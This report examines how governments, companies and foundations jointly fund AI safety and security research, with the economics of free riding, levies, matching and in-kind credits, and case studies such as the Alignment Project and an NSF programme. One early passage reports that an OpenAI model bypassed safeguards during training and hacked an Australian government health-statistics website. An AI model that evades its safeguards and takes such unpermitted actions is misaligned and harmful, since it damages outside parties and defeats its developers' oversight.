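# How governments and industry jointly fund security and safety research

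## Why governments and industry fund security and safety research together

In joint funding of security and safety research, a government and an industry, often with charitable foundations, pay for the same research programme and divide control over it. The practice is older than the AI industry. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's motor manufacturers have supported the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that studies how air pollution affects people. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, described this arrangement in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024, began with £8.22 million of public money and, according to Brian Sims in *Security Matters* magazine, an invitation to industry to add more. Governments, companies and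 foundations also fund the Alignment Project, which pays for research on getting AI systems to act as people intend.

On their own, companies tend to spend too little on security and safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others. Governments sometimes pay for all of it, but they often lack the staff, data or access to do the work well. When regulation is in dispute, companies and governments also have reason to doubt what each other's scientists report.

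### Security research and safety research

Security research looks for ways to protect systems from attackers, who want to make them fail or use them for their own ends. Studying how thieves copy car keys is one example. Safety research looks for ways to prevent harm that nobody intended, for example by studying why brakes fade on long descents. Unlike safety researchers, security researchers have to deal with opponents who adapt, such as thieves who change their methods when locks improve.

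Security and safety are harder to separate in AI, because an AI system can behave like an intruder without being told to. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This was a safety failure for OpenAI, since the model did something its makers had not intended, and a security breach for the people who ran the website.

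British funding already combines security and safety research. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a £5 million Challenge Fund. Its grants fund research on both the failure of critical systems and the deliberate misuse of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

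### Why companies underpay

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a method for finding hidden faults in AI models would cost $30 million to develop. Five companies sell such models, and each would save $4 million by using the method. The public would gain another $20 million from avoided accidents. The method is worth $40 million in all, $10 million more than it costs. Yet no company would pay $30 million to save $4 million, and even the five together would save only $20 million. If each company pays $3 million and the government pays the other $15 million, each company gains $1 million and the public gains $5 million.

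Even then, a company does better by staying out, because once the researchers publish the method, it saves its $4 million whether or not it helped pay for the research. Economists call this free riding, and any voluntary scheme has to deal with it.

Published research is close to a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Its benefits to people who did not pay for it are called spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the developers of the most advanced AI, applies this reasoning to AI safety. It argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets, and because exploratory research has fixed upfront costs. It concludes that public grants remain essential.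 To counter free riding, in which companies benefit from research they did not help fund, the paper also suggests that the law could require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. This would in effect require them to join a shared research venture.

The people harmed by AI are often not its developers' customers, which further weakens developers' incentive to fund safety research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that let people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim bears much of the harm, so the developer has less reason to pay for research that would prevent it. Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may also lose ground to rivals that put speed first.

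Companies do invest in safety, and not all of them necessarily invest too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally led the product sellers to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The model provider could invest too little, because it was not fully paid for the benefit its safety work brought to others. This result comes from game theory, not company accounts, but it suggests that a shortfall is more likely among companies that develop the underlying models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

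### Why neither side earns trust alone

The elaborate rules in many joint programmes have more to do with distrust than with a shortage of money, which would explain a subsidy but not the rules.

A company that funds research on its own product has a stake in the results, since a finding of harm can bring lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Researchers who depend on that company for their next grant also have a stake. The results can be biased even if nobody falsifies anything, because the sponsor can choose a question that is unlikely to embarrass it, choose a comparison that makes the product look good, or leave an unfavorable result unpublished. Sponsor influence is the general term for any effect a funder has on which questions researchers study or what they report.

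Rishi Sunak, who created the AI Security Institute as British prime minister, told the New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (the report also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Besides the risk of embarrassing findings, companies face a conflict over resources. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft share prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Even a company that wants safety research therefore has an ongoing reason to do less of it.

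Government has different weaknesses as a sole sponsor, and even the AI Security Institute, one of the largest and best-funded bodies of its kind, has them. Its staff of about 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. But only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 a year, and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The Star also reported that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. This was a success, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to give access.

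Governments are seldom neutral either. Britain promised the institute more money in the same package that put another £60 million into a state fund for investing in British AI companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A ministry may want both safe AI and a growing national industry, and a research finding can bring those aims into conflict.

American car makers and the EPA had reached a similar impasse by the late 1970s, when each distrusted the other's studies of exhaust fumes. Greenbaum called the result "dueling, defensive science", and it did little to advance understanding. They then set up an institute together to try to produce findings that both would accept.

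### The six steps of a joint arrangement

Any joint programme has to settle six matters, from who pays to whether the funding was effective. Some contributions may be in kind, meaning computing time, model access, staff or equipment instead of cash. Many programmes also have an administering body, which holds the money, runs the calls for proposals and signs the grant agreements.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who may control it |
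|---|---|---|
| Contribution | How much each funder gives, and whether in cash or in kind | Each funder for itself, or a legislature where the charge is compulsory |
| Priorities | Which questions the programme should answer | The funders, a government department or a scientific board |
| Selection | Which proposals receive money | An expert panel, the administering body or the funders |
| Oversight | Whether a project is on course, and whether it may change or continue | The administering body, a scientific committee or the funders' staff |
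| Publication | Who reviews the results, what appears and when | The researchers, an independent review committee or the sponsors |
| Evaluation | Whether the programme was worth its cost | An outside evaluator, a public auditor or the funders |

One party does not have to hold all six roles. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors, for instance, have a say in priorities but not in selection, oversight or review. A set of rules that keeps sponsors out of those later steps, and out of publication, is known in the field as a firewall.

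Keeping sponsors out of one decision can still leave them with influence over another. A company with no vote on which projects get funded may still determine whether a project can continue if the researchers need its models and it can withdraw them. This is a particular problem in AI, where access to a model may matter more to a research team than cash. Excluding sponsors from every decision also has a drawback, because companies may stop funding research that is of no use to them.

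When several funders or research bodies are involved, they also need a way to coordinate their work. Under centralised coordination, one body sets the priorities and allocates the money. Under networked coordination, several independent bodies keep their own budgets and align them by agreement. Under mixed coordination, a central body sets the framework and shares decisions or delivery with partly independent bodies, such as national offices or university centres. The type of coordination is separate from the source of funding, so a central body can spend private money and a network can consist entirely of government agencies.

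### The sums at stake in AI in 2026

Public budgets for AI safety are very small compared with the cost of developing AI. In May 2026 the British government's backing for the AI Security Institute totalled £360 million (about $480 million), which is not a yearly figure. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million for the year, The Star reported. In October Britain promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, about $160 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The whole package came to around £600 million, but much of it will go to biosecurity, cyber defence and support for industry.

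OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion the year before, according to financial documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*, which relied on the Financial Times and audited figures, also reported $19 billion, out of total spending of $34 billion. At that rate, the extra £120 million for the British institute would fund OpenAI's research for about three days, and the American centre's money would fund it for less than five hours. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

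Spending has risen since. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter even though its revenue reached $10 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet may make $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, but most of that money buys chips and data centres, so the total is a poor measure of research spending.

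A company's research spending includes its own safety work, so a fair comparison would need a separate figure for that work. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose one, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a partial figure in September 2026. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

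If that 6% applied to the whole $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have used about $360 million of computing for safety research in six months. This estimate is crude because the larger sum includes uses other than research, and one week may not be typical. But it is more than thirty times what the American centre was due to receive for the whole year. So companies probably already control much of the money for AI safety research, including research on their own products. Olson (2026) was more pessimistic about the companies' efforts, writing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety staff looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money for more powerful systems. That was a columnist's rough estimate across several companies, and Anthropic may do more than most.

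Contributions in kind complicate the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's £100 million, but credits can cost the giver much less than their face value. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, £100 million of credits at its normal prices might cost it about £15 million to honour, or more if they displaced paying customers.

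*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending would be justified, based on the value people place on their own survival. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it. Jones's fuller model supported spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year, more than 300 times the whole British package. Whether any such sum is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

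## Ways of combining public and private money

Governments and industry mostly use five methods to combine their research funding, and some programmes use several at once. The methods differ in how much control a funder gives up when it contributes money.

| Method | What goes in | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | Cash, merged into one budget | One decision-maker, such as a research agency | Funders wait for others to fill the pot, or leave when the money goes to work they did not want |
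| Shared pipeline | Separate budgets behind one call for proposals and one review process | Each funder, for its own money | Funders chase the same proposals and avoid awkward ones |
| Matching | A set amount from one funder for each unit that another pays | Often the company, since its choices steer the public money too | Companies count money they would have spent anyway |
| In-kind contribution | Computing time, model access, staff or equipment | The giver, often even after the research has begun | The support is worth less than its stated value, or the giver withdraws it |
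| Levy | A compulsory charge on an industry | The government, or an agency it appoints | The government sets the charge badly, or the industry regains influence by another route |

A common pot and a shared pipeline can look the same to an applicant, but they differ in how they handle a proposal that a funder dislikes. Suppose the reviewers' third choice is a project that would test one sponsor's product. With a common pot, the agency in charge can fund it along with the rest of the top ten. In a shared pipeline, which the Alignment Project uses, the sponsor can decline to fund it, and the project then goes ahead only if another funder supports it. A shared pipeline therefore gives such projects less protection, but it can attract funders who would never let somebody else control their budgets.

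### When a company will pay

A simple model illustrates the free-riding problem. Suppose an industry has n companies and one unit of research costs 1. Each company gains b from every unit, whoever pays for it. Together the companies gain nb, so the research is worth funding jointly if nb is above 1. But a company will pay for a unit alone only if its own gain, b, is at least 1.

If a unit of research costs 1 and five companies each gain 0.3 from it, the research is worth 1.5 to the industry, but no company will buy it to gain only 0.3.

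If the government adds m for every 1 a company pays, each 1 buys 1 + m units, which are worth b(1 + m) to the company, so it pays if b is at least 1/(1 + m). If b is 0.3, the match has to be about 2.33. The government then covers 70% of the cost, and the company that pays only breaks even. The other four companies each gain 0.3 from every unit without paying anything. Matching can therefore get research done, but taxpayers pay most of the cost even when all the benefit goes to the industry.

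A levy of 0.2 on each of the five companies would buy the same unit with no public money. Each company would gain 0.3 and pay 0.2, leaving it 0.1 better off. If payment were voluntary, each would do better by free riding, because a company that left the other four to buy 0.8 units would gain 0.24 without paying. The companies could prevent this by agreeing that nobody pays unless everybody does, so a company that stayed out would gain nothing. But such an agreement works only if the others would cancel the research if one refused to pay, and it becomes harder to keep as new companies enter the market.

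Unlike a match, public seed money does not make the next unit of research cheaper for a company, so a company with b at 0.3 still pays nothing. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research was launched with public money and only an invitation to industry, although the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* described the model as "catalytic". Companies may still join if membership brings them something that outsiders do not get. The laboratory's partners include GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and working with its experts may be worth more to a company than the published research.

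The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a company must gain from a matched project. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia are funding a project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, to build open AI models for scientists. NSF put in $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, a match of about 0.97. If Nvidia's contribution cost it the full $77 million, the formula implies that it expected to gain at least 51 cents from each dollar of work. That is plausible for a company that sells the chips such models run on. It would be a large gain to expect from published safety research, which competitors can use just as easily.

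### What the model leaves out

In the model every payment is new money, but companies can relabel existing spending as a contribution. Suppose a company already spends £10 million a year on the security of its own products, and the government offers to match what it spends on a joint programme. The company relabels its existing projects as part of the programme, and the government adds £10 million. The programme is then recorded as £20 million with equal shares, but the only new money is the government's £10 million.

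Economists use the word additionality for research that happens only because of a scheme. In this example, the private additionality is zero. It would be negative if the company cut its own research because public money now covered it. Economists call this crowding out and have tried to measure how often it happens.

Companies also differ in how much they gain. Suppose one large company gains 0.9 from each unit and four small ones gain 0.15 each. The total is still 1.5, but an equal levy of 0.2 would now leave each small company worse off by 0.05. A levy proportional to gains would take 0.6 from the large company and 0.1 from each small one, leaving all five better off. Governments cannot observe these gains directly, so they usually base the levy on sales or revenue.

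The government also can't tell from a levy whether the research is worth having. If each of the five companies gained only 0.1 from a unit of research that cost 1, the unit would be worth a total of 0.5 to them, but the levy would still pay for it. Companies that refuse to contribute to a voluntary scheme may be free riding, or they may have correctly judged that the research is of little use. When the public also benefits, the government has to estimate that benefit, because it could justify research that the industry alone would be right to reject.

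A company may lose more than it gains from a study that is likely to show that its product harms customers, and then no matching public contribution is large enough to make it pay. It might still contribute to improve its reputation or head off regulation, but it would then have a reason to prefer questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it. Compulsory industry payments or public money alone are probably the only reliable ways to fund such research.

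### Europe's cybersecurity partnership

In July 2016 the European Commission signed a contract with the European Cyber Security Organisation, a new association of companies and other bodies in the field. The EU would spend €450 million from its research programme, Horizon 2020, and expected companies to invest three times as much, for a total of about €1.8 billion by 2020. This ratio of private to public money, here three to one, is called leverage. EUbusiness reported that the Commission published the decision together with a plan to make Europe's cybersecurity industry more competitive. The Commission therefore wanted the partnership both to produce research and to help companies sell products.

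High leverage should raise suspicion, even though it looks like a good bargain for taxpayers. If companies put in €3 for each public euro, the public match is only a third of what they spend, and by the formula a company would pay only if it kept at least 75% of the value of the work. Companies can expect to keep that much when they develop their own products, but are much less likely to when they pay for research that everyone can use. Leverage of three to one therefore suggests either that the work was close to market and needed little public support, or that companies would have spent much of the private money anyway.

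It is hard to tell how much money companies added, because that depends on what they would have spent without the partnership. The EU had trouble tracking even its own share. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that the EU had no dedicated budget for its cybersecurity strategy and therefore no clear picture of where the money went. That finding covered EU cybersecurity spending in general and does not prove that companies broke their promise, but it means the three-to-one figure is better read as a target than as a result.

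Enthusiasm for partnerships continued despite accounting of this kind. The European Liberal Forum (2021), a political foundation, wrote that policymakers had become convinced that partnerships were the correct remedy for cyber risks. The EU has since set up a European Cybersecurity Competence Centre to manage much of this funding.

EuroHPC, another European partnership, pays for supercomputers and related research. Its private members promised €420 million in kind for Horizon 2020 projects, but auditors found that they had delivered €18.4 million, or about 4%, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*. The target rose to €900 million for the 2021–2027 programme. The auditors suggested that some partnerships might have to lower their targets for private contributions. EuroHPC may be an extreme case, since the auditors described shortfalls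 in only some of the partnerships they examined, but it shows that members may deliver little of what they pledge when there is no penalty for falling short.

### A common pot for AI safety at the National Science Foundation

NSF partnered with the private grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures to open *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme on AI safety. It offered $20 million over two years, with about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. If the $20 million included this grant, a quarter of the programme's funding was private.

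The partners had a say in the programme's goals, which the call described as joint, but no say in who received the money. NSF ran the peer review and made the awards. The two partners' staff could watch the process and read panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and they would later see information from the projects' annual reports. They could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF also barred universities from offering their own matching funds to make a proposal more attractive.

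In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to eleven projects. Researchers at Princeton would build software to monitor robots and self-driving cars and step in when needed, and a team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work mainly on power systems. Only two projects were plainly about generative AI, the kind used in chatbots. One was at Harvard and the other at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois. The call also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of AI models to find unexpected behaviour, but this work does not appear in any of NSF's eleven project summaries.

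The second round followed in 2024, and in February 2025 the researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of them came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or the study of computer-controlled machines. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to bring in other perspectives. The call may partly explain who applied, because it required every proposal to define safety precisely and give rigorous evidence for it, which is normal in control engineering but very difficult to do for a chatbot.

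Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Partnering with NSF gave it the benefit of NSF's reviewers, reach into universities and reputation for fairness, but it gave up the power to direct the money towards the systems that worried it most. The programme drew academics from established fields into safety research, but whether the arrangement was worthwhile depends on what the grant would otherwise have funded.

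NSF has since archived the programme. In a newer venture, AI Forge, it is working with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on AI for national security. Under the plan in DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose, fund and manage university-led research, with a non-profit as administrator. Nearly 130 organisations and individuals responded to DARPA's request for information, and NSF expected the forum to start work in summer 2026. Companies would therefore take part in decisions from which the earlier programme excluded its private partners.

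### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently made industry funding compulsory in gambling, a field where companies have good reason to fear the results of research. Gambling companies previously made voluntary contributions to research, education and treatment, which the charity GambleAware administered. After a consultation in late 2023, the government decided to charge all licensed gambling a levy, at rates that vary by sector to keep the burden proportionate. The levy began in April 2025, as planned in the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance*. Ian Murray, a science minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that it would provide "sustainable and independent funding", according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025).

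According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, most online gambling operators pay 1.1% of their previous year's gross gambling yield (bets taken minus winnings paid out). The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money under the direction of ministers. A fifth goes to research, and the rest to prevention and treatment. At the 1.1% rate, a company with a yield of £100 million pays £1.1 million, of which £220,000 supports research. The company cannot pay less if it dislikes a study or leave its competitors to pay instead.

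UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs most of the research programme funded by the gambling levy. Research received £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, which implies that the levy raised about £110 million in total. The research money has paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 partnerships, four policy fellows and a research centre led by four universities. UKRI expects to spend between £20 million and £25 million a year until 2030. Researchers can plan around this budget more easily than around voluntary donations, which donors can stop at any time.

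Compulsory payment did not settle every argument about industry influence. Critics noticed that UKRI had invited researchers to form partnerships with industry. UKRI explained that its definition of industry covered businesses in every sector, not just gambling. Prochaska, a critic, welcomed this but said it still left room for organisations funded by gambling companies, which might try to steer the research, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*. A company that has lost influence as a donor may therefore regain some as a partner if researchers need its data or expertise.

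The levy also ties the research budget to the size of the industry. If research led to policies that halved gambling losses, future research funding would roughly halve too, unless the levy rates changed. This is probably a minor problem, since smaller losses should mean less harm to study, and ministers can change the rates. The research is too new to judge whether the levy has made it better as well as larger and more secure.

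### Valuing credits and computing

In October 2026 AI companies made two large pledges to Britain, both in kind. One went to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government's statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, gives the sums in pounds. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) gives them in euros, which must be a mistake, because it converts 100 million euros into $134 million, the value of £100 million at the rate CNA used that day.

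OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised "up to" £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, so its contribution may be smaller. The credits can be spent only on the companies' own models (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026), so they cannot pay for biologists, laboratory equipment or competitors' models.

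The companies' gift to the lab is worth up to £200 million at list price. Providing it would cost them about £30 million if OpenAI's margin were as high as the estimate for Anthropic, though OpenAI's margin may well be lower. The government is contributing £100 million, so the gift makes up as much as two thirds of the lab's resources at list price, but less than a quarter if valued at the £30 million cost.

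The third value is what the gift is worth to the lab, which depends on what the lab would have bought with cash. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it would have spent £40 million of its own money on these models. The first £40 million of credits saves it that amount. The other £160 million pays for extra use that the lab would not have bought at full price. If the lab values that extra use at half its price, the whole gift is worth £120 million to it. Unused credits are worth nothing to the lab, and the companies spend nothing on them.

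The right way to value an in-kind contribution depends on the purpose. A matching scheme should use the cost to the giver, because that best measures what the company gives up. Worth to the recipient is a better guide to how much research will happen. List price is easy to announce but is at best an upper limit on the other two values.

Low costs also explain why AI companies are so willing to give credits. If a unit of credits has a list price of 1 and is worth that much to researchers, it might cost the company only 0.15 to provide. A company that gains 0.3 from the resulting research will then give the unit without matching funds, and it would break even if researchers valued the unit at half its list price. A government that accepts such gifts can therefore get useful research that companies would not have paid for in cash, as long as it does not reward them as if they had given the full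 list price.

Nvidia announced the other pledge on 14 October. It will provide computing worth $50 million a year for five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. At the exchange rate later that month, the yearly sum was about £37 million, more than seven times the AI Security Institute's entire Challenge Fund. Most of the computing will go to the wider British research community, and some to Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London, Nvidia said. University College London's laboratory is exploring new open-source AI architectures, which could improve AI systems' capabilities as easily as their safety, so it matters who decides what counts as safety research.

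How much computing the $50 million represents depends on the hourly price Nvidia assigns to its chips. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour for one advanced chip, $50 million covers 20 million hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. At $5 an hour, it covers half as many. A pledge stated in chip-hours would avoid this problem, although an hour on an old chip would still be worth less than an hour on a new one.

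Nvidia's cost is harder to estimate than that of the model companies. It will deliver the computing through British cloud companies in its partner network, and may have to pay them close to the market price. If so, each pound of the gift would cost Nvidia more than a pound of model credits costs Anthropic, although Nvidia could recover some of the money when those companies buy more chips. Nvidia also has less at stake than OpenAI or Anthropic if researchers find a dangerous fault in a particular chatbot. Researchers' salaries will still have to come from somewhere else, and without that money much of the computing could go unused.

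## Two pooled funds for AI safety research

AI companies have paid into at least two pooled funds for safety research by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences have backed both, so the differences between the funds probably come more from who runs them than from who pays for them. The AI Safety Fund lists no government donors, so it gives a rough idea of how companies and foundations organise such a fund themselves.

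### How the Alignment Project reached £27 million

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders (UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. They offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, and venture capital for start-ups working on alignment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

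By February 2026, when the institute announced the first awards, the total had grown by £12 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders also joined, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave no separate figures for them. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that the project now had £27 million and 16 backers, including the institute.

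It is unclear how much of this was cash. If the £27 million includes all £5 million of Amazon's credits and the rest is money, the fund had £22 million in cash, but it may have had less. The institute later also offered researchers API credits, which pay for using a company's AI models over the internet, and Microsoft may have given computing instead of money. Any venture capital in the total would differ from both grants and credits, because investors receive a stake in the company and hope to profit from it. OpenAI called its contribution a grant and stated it in dollars, so it was probably cash.

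### From application to payment

Suppose a university team wants £450,000 for an 18-month study. It first submits a short form. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the form to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on what the team will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. The form goes to the whole coalition, so the team does not have to approach 16 funders separately.

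Advisers from the institute, called Research Sponsors although they provide no money, then assess the form. They ask whether the research is relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it. A proposal must pass on all five points, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The timetable for the first round allowed one week between the deadline and the results, which meant assessing more than 160 of the 800-plus applications each working day. The institute set this timetable before it knew how many people would apply and may have taken longer in practice, but an initial screening at close to that speed could only be rough.

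A shortlisted team spends three or four weeks with a Research Sponsor, who helps it tighten its methods, plan and budget. The Research Sponsor then steps aside while a separate panel assesses the full proposal and a selection board makes the decision. The institute keeps its advisers off the panel because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal is likely to favour it.

That rule deals with favouritism among advisers, but not with influence from funders. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The Alignment Project is therefore a shared application process rather than a single common fund. NSF was stricter in its AI safety programme and gave the private partners no part in selection.

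Funders can also set their own grant terms. The AI Security Institute does not negotiate its standard agreement, but other funders may use a different one, so two teams in the same round may work under different rules. This matters most for publication. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the institute said this would depend on the funder and the project, and told them to check before releasing results. It mentioned venture capital as a case where commercial information might need protection. Its answer leaves open whether a company that gives a grant could restrict what researchers publish.

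Researchers own any intellectual property they develop, but they must give the project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the project may extend to others. A public body, and potentially the AI companies in the coalition, could therefore use a new safety method without paying for it.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. The team in the example would spend an average of £25,000 a month and claim it back. A large university can manage this easily, but a small non-profit may have to borrow or delay hiring. In exceptional cases the institute may make one payment in advance. Paying in arrears protects taxpayers, because the institute can stop paying before it has handed over the whole grant. If a team cannot finish its project, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

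The Research Sponsor becomes involved again once the project is running, typically through monthly calls with the team. Companies can also apply, but only some of the funders accept them. A company may receive an investment in exchange for a stake in it instead of a grant.

### Success rates and average awards

The institute received "800+" applications. The calculations below use 800, so the true success rates were slightly lower.

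| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications shortlisted | 101 of 800 | 12.6% |
| Shortlisted proposals funded | 60 of 101 | 59% |
| Applications funded | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |
| Average award at face value | £27 million ÷ 60 | £450,000 |
| Average award in cash, if £5 million was credits | £22 million ÷ 60 | £367,000 |
| OpenAI's share of the total | £5.6 million ÷ £27 million | 21% |
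| OpenAI's share of the cash, if £5 million was credits | £5.6 million ÷ £22 million | 25% |

The institute rejected most applicants at the first stage, after they had written about 1,200 words. Only 41 teams reached the shortlist but received no funding. This spared researchers a lot of wasted work, but the institute made most of its rejections when it knew least about the proposals. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winning projects came from eight countries.

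At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The later £12 million paid for the other 27 or so, including about 12 funded by OpenAI's share. According to OpenAI, the institute already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals, so the later money could fund research quickly and with little extra administration. It is unclear whether all of that money added to total funding for safety research, because OpenAI might otherwise have given its share to safety researchers another way.

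The projects are more varied than those in NSF's first round. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a way of training AI models that should make the outcome easier to predict. AI companies might not have done this work themselves. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, argued in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they focus on work only they can do and partly because of groupthink. OpenAI made a milder version of this argument when it announced its grant. Both had an interest in making it, since Irving was about to start an independent research organisation and OpenAI was publicising a donation, but the first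 awards are consistent with it.

Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, whose members guide the fund's "direction and research focus", according to the AI Security Institute. The institute's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards and gave the decision to the selection board, not the advisers. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this case.

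### OpenAI's money and the choice of projects

OpenAI is providing about a fifth of a fund whose researchers may find fault with OpenAI's products. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects and would only let more of the reviewed proposals go ahead. But the fund's written rules let each funder score proposals in its own way.

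OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because the company may not have used that right. The timing also supports its account. Full proposals were due on 15 October 2025, and the institute planned to notify applicants by 19 November, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. If the panel had finished before OpenAI agreed to pay, OpenAI could not have affected the panel's scores. But neither OpenAI nor the institute gave the date of that agreement when they announced the money.

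They also did not explain how the institute matched OpenAI's money to projects. Suppose the panel ranked all 101 proposals and the other funders' money ran out after number 48. If OpenAI's grant paid for numbers 49 to 60, OpenAI had no influence on the selection. If OpenAI could choose any 12 of the remaining 53, it would have shaped which research took place without changing the review process. It could, for example, have passed over a study likely to expose a weakness in its models, though there is no evidence that it did. The institute could settle the matter by publishing the panel's ranking and each project's funder.

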